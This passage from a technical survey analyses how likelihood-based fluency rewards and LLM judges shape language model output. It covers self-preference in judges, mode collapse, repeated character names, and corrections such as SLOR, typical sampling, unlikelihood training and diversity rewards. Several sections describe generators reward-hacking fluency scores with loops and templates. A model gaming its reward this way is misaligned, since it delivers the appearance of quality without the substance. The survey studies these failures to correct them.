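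Later work found a smaller role for perplexity. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) had a judge compare answers in different languages. The correlations between its preferences and the difference in log-perplexity were −0.3 to −0.4, so the difference explained only 9% to 16% of the variation in preferences. At the same difference in perplexity, the judge was more likely to choose an English answer over a Chinese one than over another English one.

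The self-preference that Wataoka and colleagues tried to explain has also become harder to establish. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) replaced a judge's own wrong answers with other models' wrong answers and reran the comparisons from four well-known papers. On average, the judge's uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), some of the ten recent judges gave their own work higher raw scores than others' work, and some gave it lower ones. GPT-5.5 rated its own work 0.86 points higher, and Grok 4.3 rated its own 0.67 points lower. The apparent self-preference disappeared once the comparison included controls.

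Self-preference does not always disappear when there is an objectively correct answer. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked judges whether programs would pass particular tests, then ran the programs to check. Eight of the 12 judges were clearly more likely to wrongly predict a pass for their own programs than for those of unrelated models. For GPT-5 the ratio was 20 to 1, but it made few mistakes overall, and small counts can produce large ratios. Self-preference is a poor measure of likelihood bias, whatever causes it.

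Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tested the preference for predictable text on its own. They followed two open 7-billion-parameter model families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, through each stage of training. Every version judged 200 pairs of short stories from the other family, and the analysis held length constant. When asked which story was better, no trained judge had an estimated preference for the more predictable story that exceeded its base model's by as much as one percentage point. Because the study used only ten story prompts, the data are also consistent with an increase of up to 2.7 points on an average pair, which is still small.

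When asked which story was "more creative", Zephyr's model after supervised fine-tuning chose a story's words in random order over the story itself 87% of the time. Using its answers as a reward would therefore usually favour scrambled text, which is a worse problem than a slight bias towards predictable prose.

### Sameness in current assistants

Assistants tend to write alike, as the grammatical templates in OLMo-7B's summaries of film reviews showed. Different models also give similar answers to open-ended requests, and tests that repeatedly sample one model can miss this. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) study this similarity between models.

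Character names are easier to count than templates. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde collected 44,782 stories in four languages from 20 models, using eight ways of prompting (*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, 2026). With ordinary prompts, two characters drawn at random from a model's stories had the same first name 7.3% of the time on average, about the same rate as if a writer used just 14 names equally often. The favourite names, which include Elara and Elias, differ by model and language. Turning on a model's reasoning mode did not make the names more varied.

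Banning the usual names mostly led the models to overuse other names, and the share of names that appear in civil registries fell by more than half. A better method had the model write the story with placeholders and then propose several sets of names with probabilities, as in verbalized sampling. This cut repeats by 89%. Adding a program that counted past names and favoured new ones lowered the repeat rate to 0.4%.

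### Separating a likelihood bonus from other causes

A likelihood bonus raises the probabilities of equally useful answers to a power above 1, which widens the gaps between them but keeps their order. If the bonus alone caused the collapse, an assistant's most probable answer would also be its base model's most probable answer.

Sharpening does not seem to explain the recurrent names. Mozo Quesada and colleagues note that these names appear orders of magnitude more often in model output than in human writing. If the base model matched human writing, sharpening it should instead produce the names most common in that writing. This is not conclusive, because the base model's training text may have included machine-written stories, and some prompts may call for unusual names. Measuring each name's probability under the base model would settle the question.

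Narrow fine-tuning data is a more likely cause of this repetition than rater preference. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite Hamilton and Mimno, who traced a recurring pattern involving Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in the post-training data of one open model. A model that imitates those stories will repeat their names whether or not raters like the names.

Passing the test would not prove that a bonus was at work either, because the preference-training stage can cause collapse by itself. In GX-Chen and colleagues' experiment with equal rewards, most runs settled on the number the original model was most likely to produce. A weak KL penalty also lets training magnify tiny differences in reward, even when the data has no typicality bias.

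The timing of the change is better evidence. Nik Khah and Bahreini used each model version in their two families to generate 20 stories for each of ten prompts. They measured how well the other family's base model predicted the stories. They also measured familiarity within the family by comparing the final model's loss on each story with that of the same family's base model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is the stage that uses preference pairs.

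| Stage | OLMo-2, outside reader's loss | Zephyr, outside reader's loss | OLMo-2, final model's loss minus base model's | Zephyr, final model's loss minus base model's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.915 nats per token | 2.105 nats per token | +0.434 | +0.243 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 9.2% lower | 24.9% lower | −0.121 | −0.139 |
| DPO | 7.0% lower | 24.0% lower | −0.567 | −0.325 |

To an outside reader, the writing became more predictable during supervised fine-tuning and no more so during DPO. A preference stage that rewarded base-model likelihood should have lowered the loss further. Instead, DPO made the stories more familiar only to the family's own final model, which looks more like the growth of a house style than a general move towards probable text. (For Zephyr, the last figure is partly an artefact, because the DPO model is also the final model and was scoring its own stories.)

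This is the most direct evidence against typicality bias as the main cause, at least for these two families. However, the models are small, the outside reader is not the base model that the theory refers to, and stories can resemble one another without becoming more predictable. Other studies disagree about which training stage matters. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) report that some model families lose most of their variety during supervised fine-tuning and others during DPO. They also describe an earlier study in which reinforcement learning from human feedback made summaries less varied but did not meaningfully change the diversity of answers to general instructions.

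Chat formatting, the fixed layout that marks who is speaking, may also narrow output, according to a study by Yun and colleagues cited in *Verbalized Sampling*. Chat formatting cannot explain the results for OLMo-2 and Zephyr, because Nik Khah and Bahreini gave every version the same prompt without it.

The remaining candidate is error from training on too few examples. Skobelev and colleagues measure variety by the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are identical. Suppose people answer a question "yes" half the time, so two answers match 50% of the time. If small samples lead half of the trained models to say "yes" 60% of the time and the other half 40%, the average across models is still 50%. But each model gives matching answers 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time, so random error alone has reduced variety.

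Systematic error can work in either direction. Let p be the true distribution and b the average error of the trained models. The expected collision probability exceeds the true one by

variance + Σ b² + 2 Σ p × b

with the sums running over all possible answers. The first two terms are never negative, but the third can be negative enough to outweigh them, for instance when the models start out flatter than the data. To test this, Skobelev and colleagues trained small GPT models on two artificial languages whose true probabilities they knew, with 100 models at each of 100 sample sizes. Some settings produced too little variety and others too much.

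They also fine-tuned four instruction-tuned models on people's answers to opinion surveys. Three of the four began with 1.6 to 2.9 times the human collision probability, and all four came close to the human level with enough examples. For solutions to programming problems, a looser measure based on similarity started at 0.74 to 1.64 times the human level and moved towards it, whether it started above or below.

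Imitating varied data can therefore restore variety, so low diversity is not built into language models. But the experiments don't show how much of an ordinary assistant's sameness comes from small samples, because preference training does not aim to reproduce the variety of human answers. Skobelev and colleagues prove that the gap in collision probability cannot exceed the square root of KL(p‖q), where q is the trained model. This bound guarantees little for long answers, because an error of 0.005 nats per token adds up to 1 nat over 200 tokens, and at 1 nat the bound allows any gap.

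Training the reward model on more preference pairs would help separate this cause from typicality bias, because more data reduces estimation error but makes the model reproduce the raters' bias more accurately. A stricter test would be to train two assistants from the same base model, choosing the preference pairs for one of them so that likelihood no longer predicts which answer people picked. If typicality bias matters, that assistant should give more varied answers than the other, especially in short outputs such as jokes and names.

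## Changing the score or the way it is used

Most corrections to a fluency reward fix only one of its failures. Some change the formula to reduce the penalty for rare words or the reward for repetition. Others apply likelihood to text that the generator did not write, which removes most of what the generator can gain by using a template.

### Subtracting word frequency

The syntactic log-odds ratio (SLOR), a measure from a 2012 paper by Pauls and Klein, compares a text's likelihood with the frequencies of its words:

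SLOR(y) = (log p(y) − log u(y)) / n

Here u(y) is the product of the words' overall frequencies and n is the number of tokens. A rare name lowers both log p(y) and log u(y). If replacing "Dan Smith" with "Kenji Mizoguchi" lowers both by 5 nats, the score stays the same. Under the negative perplexity that Xie and colleagues used, the rarer name lowered the score.

SLOR does not correct the bias towards loops. Repeating a phrase leaves the average word frequency unchanged, so SLOR rises by exactly as much as the mean log-likelihood. In the earlier example of an 8-token phrase repeated five times, the average negative log-likelihood falls from 3 nats per token to 0.58. If the average based on word frequency alone is 7 nats, SLOR rises from 4 to 6.4. If the phrase instead consists of rare words, with 12 nats each based on frequency alone and 10 in context the first time, the same loop scores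 about 10. SLOR therefore gives higher scores to loops of rare words than to loops of common ones.

SLOR also favours set phrases. It is highest where the context makes a word far more predictable than its frequency suggests, which is generally true of words in a set phrase. For example, "evidence" is much more likely after "there is insufficient" than in general, so it raises the score.

*Efficient and Interpretable Compressive Text Summarisation with Unsupervised Dual-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tang, Gao and colleagues, 2023) used SLOR as a reward, with twice the weight of its reward for content. The summariser picks a fixed number of words from a news article and keeps them in their original order, which makes loops unlikely. The paper measures quality only by word overlap with human summaries. On all three datasets, the summariser scored slightly below a baseline that takes the first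 words of the article (34.6 against 34.9 on the largest). The paper's comparisons do not isolate the effect of SLOR, so they provide little evidence about whether it is a good reward.

### Aiming for ordinary likelihood

People write text of middling likelihood, so another approach is to aim for that level. Mirostat, a sampling method by Basu and colleagues, lets the user set a target for information content in bits per token. Before sampling each token, it estimates how quickly the probabilities fall with rank. It uses this estimate and a limit, which starts at twice the target, to choose k, and then samples from the k most probable tokens. If the sampled token carried more information than the target, Mirostat lowers the limit, and if it carried less, Mirostat raises it.

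This feedback counters a drift that Basu and colleagues found in simpler methods. With a small fixed k, perplexity falls as the text gets longer, until the text repeats itself, while with a large k, perplexity rises and the text becomes incoherent. But Mirostat can only remove improbable tokens. With a small GPT-2 model, it could not hold targets above about 5 bits, roughly the level unrestricted sampling produces.

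Meister, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Locally Typical Sampling*, let the target vary from word to word. They argue that speakers avoid words that carry either very much or very little information. At each step, their method computes the entropy H of the model's next-token distribution and ranks every token v by

|−log p(v) − H|

It then keeps tokens, starting with the smallest values, until their probabilities add up to a threshold τ, and samples from those. When many words could follow, H is high and the method favours fairly informative words. H is near zero when only one word fits, so the method picks that word.

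The coin that lands heads 60% of the time shows a limit of this rule. Its entropy is 0.67 nats per flip, and the surprisal is 0.51 nats for heads and 0.92 for tails. Heads is closer to the entropy, so at τ = 0.2 the method keeps only heads and produces 100 heads in a row. Meister and colleagues use this same sequence to show that the most probable outcome can be untypical. At τ = 0.95, the method keeps both sides.

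Meister and colleagues tested the method on stories from a fine-tuned GPT-2 Large. Five workers rated each of 200 stories per method. In the table, repetition is the share of tokens that had already appeared shortly before. The rating is the average of scores for fluency, coherence and interest on a scale from 1 to 5, with a standard error of 0.02.

| Source of the story | Repetition | Human rating |
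|---|---|---|
| People | 0.28 | 4.12 |
| Plain random sampling | 0.26 | 4.13 |
| Top 30 tokens | 0.35 | 4.13 |
| Mirostat, target of 3 bits | 0.34 | 4.12 |
| Locally typical, τ = 0.2 | 0.30 | 4.15 |
| Locally typical, τ = 0.95 | 0.31 | 4.13 |

Typical sampling repeats less than Mirostat or sampling from the top 30 tokens, but not less than sampling from the most probable tokens that together hold 95% of the probability (0.30). Plain sampling repeats less than all of these. The story ratings barely differ, even between human and generated stories. For news summaries, beam search had the highest rating (4.35, against 4.32 for typical sampling and 4.31 for human summaries). This fits the earlier finding that high likelihood does less harm when the source determines most of the content.

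Neither method changes the model. Using them as rewards is harder, because training can find unusual texts that meet the target. A reward for local typicality would accept loops, because continuing a loop is so probable that it counts as typical. Suppose that in the middle of a loop, the model gives the next repeated token a probability of 0.98 and spreads the rest evenly over 1,000 others. The entropy is 0.24 nats and the repeated token's surprisal is 0.02 nats, a gap of only 0.22. The surprisal of a well-chosen specific word can easily differ from the entropy by 3 nats.

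A fixed target for the whole text would at least penalise pure loops. If M is the mean log-likelihood of the generated text and m is that of good human writing, the reward could be −|M − m|, which falls as M moves away from m in either direction. *Keep it Simple* only caps the likelihood score, so a loop still gets the maximum score, but no more than ordinary text does.

The same system has a fully two-sided reward for word frequency. It compares the words the generator added with the words it removed, measuring frequency on a logarithmic scale from 0 to 8. The reward is highest when the added words are 0.4 points more common than the removed ones, which is the median difference in professional simplifications. It falls to zero at a difference of 0 or 0.8, so the generator loses reward if its vocabulary becomes too plain.

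It is unclear whether anyone has trained a generator on a two-sided likelihood reward. The obvious way to exploit one is to mix text that is too predictable with text that is too unpredictable. The 48-token loop above averages 0.58 nats per token. Replacing six of its repeated tokens with random ones at 12 nats each would raise the average to about 2.07, a perplexity of 8, if the rest stayed equally predictable. The text would be worse than before, but its perplexity would be close to the level that raters liked best in the GPT-2 experiments.

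### Filtering and penalising repetition

A designer who is mainly worried about loops can measure them directly. Lin and colleagues did this to exclude repetitive continuations as the better output in a pair, but they still used high perplexity to choose the worse output.

Loops have low perplexity, so this rule will hardly ever pick one as the worse output. It stops training from rewarding loops but does not discourage them. The average repetition score fell from 2.80 to 2.58, while ordinary further training on the same data lowered it to 2.43. When Lin and colleagues replaced perplexity with Mistral-7B's ratings, they also let repetitive continuations serve as the worse output, and the score fell to 2.20. The ratings may have contributed to that fall, but marking loops as bad examples is sensible either way.

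Unlikelihood training, the method of Welleck and colleagues, adds this loss for a set C of unwanted next tokens:

−Σ log(1 − p(c)), summed over every c in C

In the version for whole sequences, the model writes a continuation, and a token is unwanted if it is part of a series of tokens that has already occurred. The loss is 3.9 when the model gives an unwanted token a probability of 0.98, but only 0.1 when the probability is 0.1, so it mostly penalises repeats to which the model gives a high probability.

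Lagutin, Gavrilov and Kalaidin (2021), in *Implicit Unlikelihood Training*, added reinforcement learning. Their reward is 1 minus the share of duplicate four-token sequences in a continuation. They alternated between updates on this reward, unlikelihood updates and ordinary training on Wikipedia text. These are their results for a small GPT-2 model, with one of several settings shown for the combination:

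| Training, alternating with ordinary updates | Duplicates, greedy decoding | Duplicates, sampling from the top 90% | Perplexity of human text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikelihood | 5.6% | 0.6% | 19.4 |
| Repetition reward | 3.2% | 0.7% | 19.4 |
| Both | 0.7% | 0.7% | 19.2 |

The combination nearly eliminated loops under greedy decoding without making the model worse at predicting human text. Ordinary sampling left little repetition to remove. The method was sensitive to training choices. Proximal policy optimisation, a common alternative to plain REINFORCE, made perplexity unstable, and scoring tokens one at a time worked less well than scoring the whole continuation.

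Lagutin and colleagues did not combine this with a fluency reward, which would favour repetition. A generator trained on both could learn forms of repetition that the count misses. The text "page 1, page 2, page 3" is very easy to predict, but it never repeats a sequence of four tokens because every such sequence contains a new number. The count also doesn't compare outputs with one another, so it would not detect a generator reusing the template "X talks with Y about the Z" in every output.

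### Retraining the scorer

A frozen scoring model keeps the same weaknesses throughout training. *Keep it Simple* reports that a generator can learn to exploit them, for example by altering capitalisation. The paper therefore adds a discriminator, a classifier that estimates the probability that a person wrote a given paragraph. The program collects the generator's outputs and the original paragraphs, and retrains the discriminator each time it has 2,000 examples, so the score adapts as the generator's outputs change.

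Such a discriminator can notice a shared template even though it reads one paragraph at a time. If it sees equal numbers of human and generated texts and learns perfectly, its score for a text y is

h(y) / (h(y) + π(y))

where h is the distribution of human writing and π is the generator's. Suppose human writing follows the example with one template and 990 specific texts, and the generator has collapsed until the template makes up 91% of its output. The template scores 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.91), or about 0.01, while each specific text scores about 0.92. Overuse itself lowers the reward, and the pressure disappears only when the generator uses each text as often as people do. No fixed score for single texts can do this.

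Discriminators are less reliable in practice. In *Keep it Simple*, the human examples are the original paragraphs, so the discriminator cannot penalise a verbatim copy, and it may treat simple wording as a sign of machine writing. Other parts of the reward have to counteract both problems. If a discriminator becomes so good that it scores every candidate near zero, the rewards hardly differ and the generator has little to learn from. A discriminator can also learn too little, as the fixed one in Hosking and Riedel's experiment did.

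The published results do not show how much the discriminator helps, because no comparison removed it alone. Removing all the fluency rewards produced broken sentences. Crowdworkers finished a comprehension task 18% faster with the system's simplified articles than with the originals, but the simplified articles were shorter, and the gain was 6% after adjusting for length.

*Keep it Simple* also multiplies its rewards instead of adding them, which removes the need to find the right weights and prevents a high score for fluency from making up for a score of zero on content. With the illustrative numbers for the Summary Loop, one fixed sentence for every article scores zero because it has no coverage, and a list of keywords scores zero because it has no fluency. Multiplication does not eliminate the template with slots, which scores 0.094 × 0.75 = 0.071, just ahead of the average human headline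 at 0.144 × 0.479 = 0.069.

### Scoring text that the generator did not write

All of these methods still judge what the generator writes. A different approach has the generator write reasoning or a plan, and scores how much that helps a language model predict a real text. For a context x, generated reasoning a and the real continuation y*, the reward is

log p(y* | x, a) − log p(y* | x)

The generator cannot make y* more generic, because a person has already written it. Suppose the next word in an article is "Mizoguchi", with a probability of 0.02. Reasoning that identifies the film director might raise this to 0.5, for a reward of log(0.5/0.02), or about 3.2. A stock phrase such as "let me think about what comes next" is itself highly probable, but its reward is close to zero because it leaves the probability of "Mizoguchi" near 0.02.

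*RLP* (Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues, 2025) applied this reward to ordinary text such as web pages and textbooks. The model writes up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning before one token in each document, and the same network then predicts that token. For the baseline, a copy of the network whose parameters are a slowly updated average of past ones predicts the token from the context without the reasoning.

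The average reward equals the baseline's cross-entropy minus the cross-entropy with the reasoning. A perfect baseline has the lowest possible cross-entropy, so no reasoning could produce a positive average reward against it. Any positive average reward must therefore come from correcting the baseline's mistakes.

Hatamizadeh and colleagues update the baseline slowly in order to discourage reward hacking. In the algorithm they print, though, the baseline makes no difference to the updates. For each position, the program samples several pieces of reasoning and subtracts their average reward from each one. The baseline is the same for all of them, so it cancels:

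rᵢ − average r = log p(y* | x, aᵢ) − average of log p(y* | x, aⱼ) over all samples j

Training therefore favours the reasoning that makes the real token most probable, whatever the baseline. Using real text as the target provides most of the protection against templates.

On a set of mathematics and science tests, this training raised the average score of Qwen3-1.7B-Base from 30.3% to 36.0%, while ordinary further training on the same text raised it to only 30.9%. After both versions went through the same later training, they scored 42.5% and 39.9%, respectively. In a separate comparison, a KL penalty slightly lowered the average, from 42.2% to about 41.4%. Reasoning length mattered far more. With a limit of 64 tokens, the average was 11.5%, well below the untrained model's score.

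*Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) uses a simpler reward that depends only on whether the model predicts the next token correctly, and argues that this minimises the risk of reward hacking. But an all-or-nothing reward does not encourage the model to have the right level of confidence. For the biased coin, always guessing heads earns the most reward, while a log-probability reward favours reporting a 60% chance of heads. In a comparison with equal computation, Hatamizadeh and colleagues found that their own method averaged 42.9% and Reinforcement Pre-Training averaged 35.7%.

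He et al. classify both methods separately from the confidence rewards that collapsed in their experiments, because the text provides a standard that does not depend on the model's own state. Their evidence that such external rewards avoid collapse is preliminary, since it comes from a test in which models checked their own answers, not from rewards based on real text.

The most relevant experiment for creative writing is in *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation* (Gurung and Lapata, 2025). It uses 30 books published in 2024 or later, to reduce the chance that they were in the models' training data. A model is given a summary of the story so far, notes on the main characters, the previous chapter and a short synopsis of the next one, and writes a detailed plan. A frozen copy of the original model measures how much the plan lowers the perplexity of the actual next chapter. In pairwise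 comparisons, human judges preferred the chapters written from the trained model's plans on almost every criterion, especially in science fiction and fantasy.

Gurung and Lapata convert the percentage fall in perplexity into a reward in steps:

| Fall in perplexity | Reward |
|---|---|
| Less than 0.05% | 0 |
| 0.05% to 1% | 0.5 |
| 1% to 2% | 0.9 |
| 2% or more | 1 |

The low first step helps early in training, when the average plan made perplexity slightly worse, but it could also let generic plans earn reward. If perplexity is 20, a fall of 0.01 is enough for half the maximum reward. A chat model may assign too much probability to prose that is tidier than real fiction, so a standing instruction such as "write in a novelist's style, with dialogue" could lower perplexity a little for every chapter. Such a template would earn reward by correcting an error that the frozen model makes everywhere,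 though a plan with the right events should still earn more.

The reward also favours the author's own continuation, so a plan for a better chapter gets no reward unless it helps to predict the author's words. The frozen model that writes the final chapter keeps whatever stock names and phrases it had, because the reward does not compare the finished chapters.

### Rewarding variety

Methods that reward variety compare outputs with one another. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) changes how direct preference optimisation chooses its pairs. The model writes several responses to a prompt, and a reward model scores them. The program then picks the response that differs most from the others among those above a quality threshold as the better output, and the one that differs least among those below it as the worse output.

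Suppose a model writes four jokes, and the threshold is 0.7:

| Response | Quality | Difference from the others | Ordinary choice | Diversity-based choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock joke | 0.90 | 0.1 | Better | – |
| Unusual joke | 0.75 | 0.8 | – | Better |
| Dull, weak joke | 0.30 | 0.2 | – | Worse |
| Nonsense | 0.10 | 0.9 | Worse | – |

Training no longer makes the stock joke more probable, but the program never marks it as the worse output, so it becomes less probable only as other jokes become more probable. The program doesn't mark the nonsense as worse either, because it is so unlike everything else. The threshold sets how much quality the designer will give up for variety, since a joke rated 0.75 now beats one rated 0.90.

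A fluency score could set such a threshold. Texts would have to be fluent enough to pass, but the generator would gain nothing by making them more predictable than that. This resembles the ceiling in *Keep it Simple*, except that the texts that pass would be judged on variety.

The comparison covers only responses to the same prompt, so a model that told the same ten jokes for every prompt would still be scored as varied, although a quality score that checked relevance might penalize the irrelevant ones. To prevent this, the program would also have to compare responses across prompts, as the Summary Loop's guard rail against templates does.

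*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) rewards variety and quality together during reinforcement learning. Models trained with its method, Darling, solved more competition mathematics problems than models trained with GRPO. The share solved in a single attempt was 3.5 percentage points higher for a 4-billion-parameter model and 1.9 points higher for a 14-billion-parameter model. The share solved at least once in 128 attempts was 7.6 and 10.2 points higher, respectively. Rewarding variety therefore did not reduce accuracy here, and it may have helped the models find solutions during training.

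Mathematics suits this method because an answer key keeps eccentric wrong answers from earning a reward. In fiction, a reward model has to filter out bad stories instead. If training has led it to give higher scores to familiar wording, the most original stories may fall below the threshold and be excluded before variety is measured.

### Failures and corrections

The table includes three corrections from earlier sections for comparison. "Templates" means the same wording in outputs for many different inputs.

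| Correction | Penalty on rare words | Loops | Templates | Main remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLOR | Largely removed | Not addressed | Not addressed | Favours set phrases and loops of rare words |
| Target perplexity while sampling | Reduced | Mostly prevented | Not addressed | Leaves the model itself unchanged |
| Ceiling on likelihood | Reduced | No extra reward | No extra reward | Loops and templates still earn full marks |
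| Repetition filter | Not addressed | No longer rewarded | Not addressed | Does not discourage loops |
| Unlikelihood and repetition rewards | Not addressed | Mostly prevented | Not addressed | Misses patterns with small changes |
| Retrained discriminator | Reduced | Penalised once common | Penalised once common | Hard to keep in balance with the generator |
| Likelihood of real text | Does not apply to the reasoning | Earn little | Earn little | Generic hints can help a little everywhere |
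| Diversity-based preferences | Reduced if the measure counts rare wording as different | Depends on the measure | Reduced within a prompt | Depends on the quality threshold |
| Mutual information | Reduced | Reduced if probable for any input | Reduced | Can damage grammar |
| Guard rail on word positions | Not addressed | Needs a separate rule | Penalised if the words line up | Misses templates whose words shift position |
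| Stronger KL penalty | Reduced | Reduced | Reduced | Also limits any improvement from the reward |
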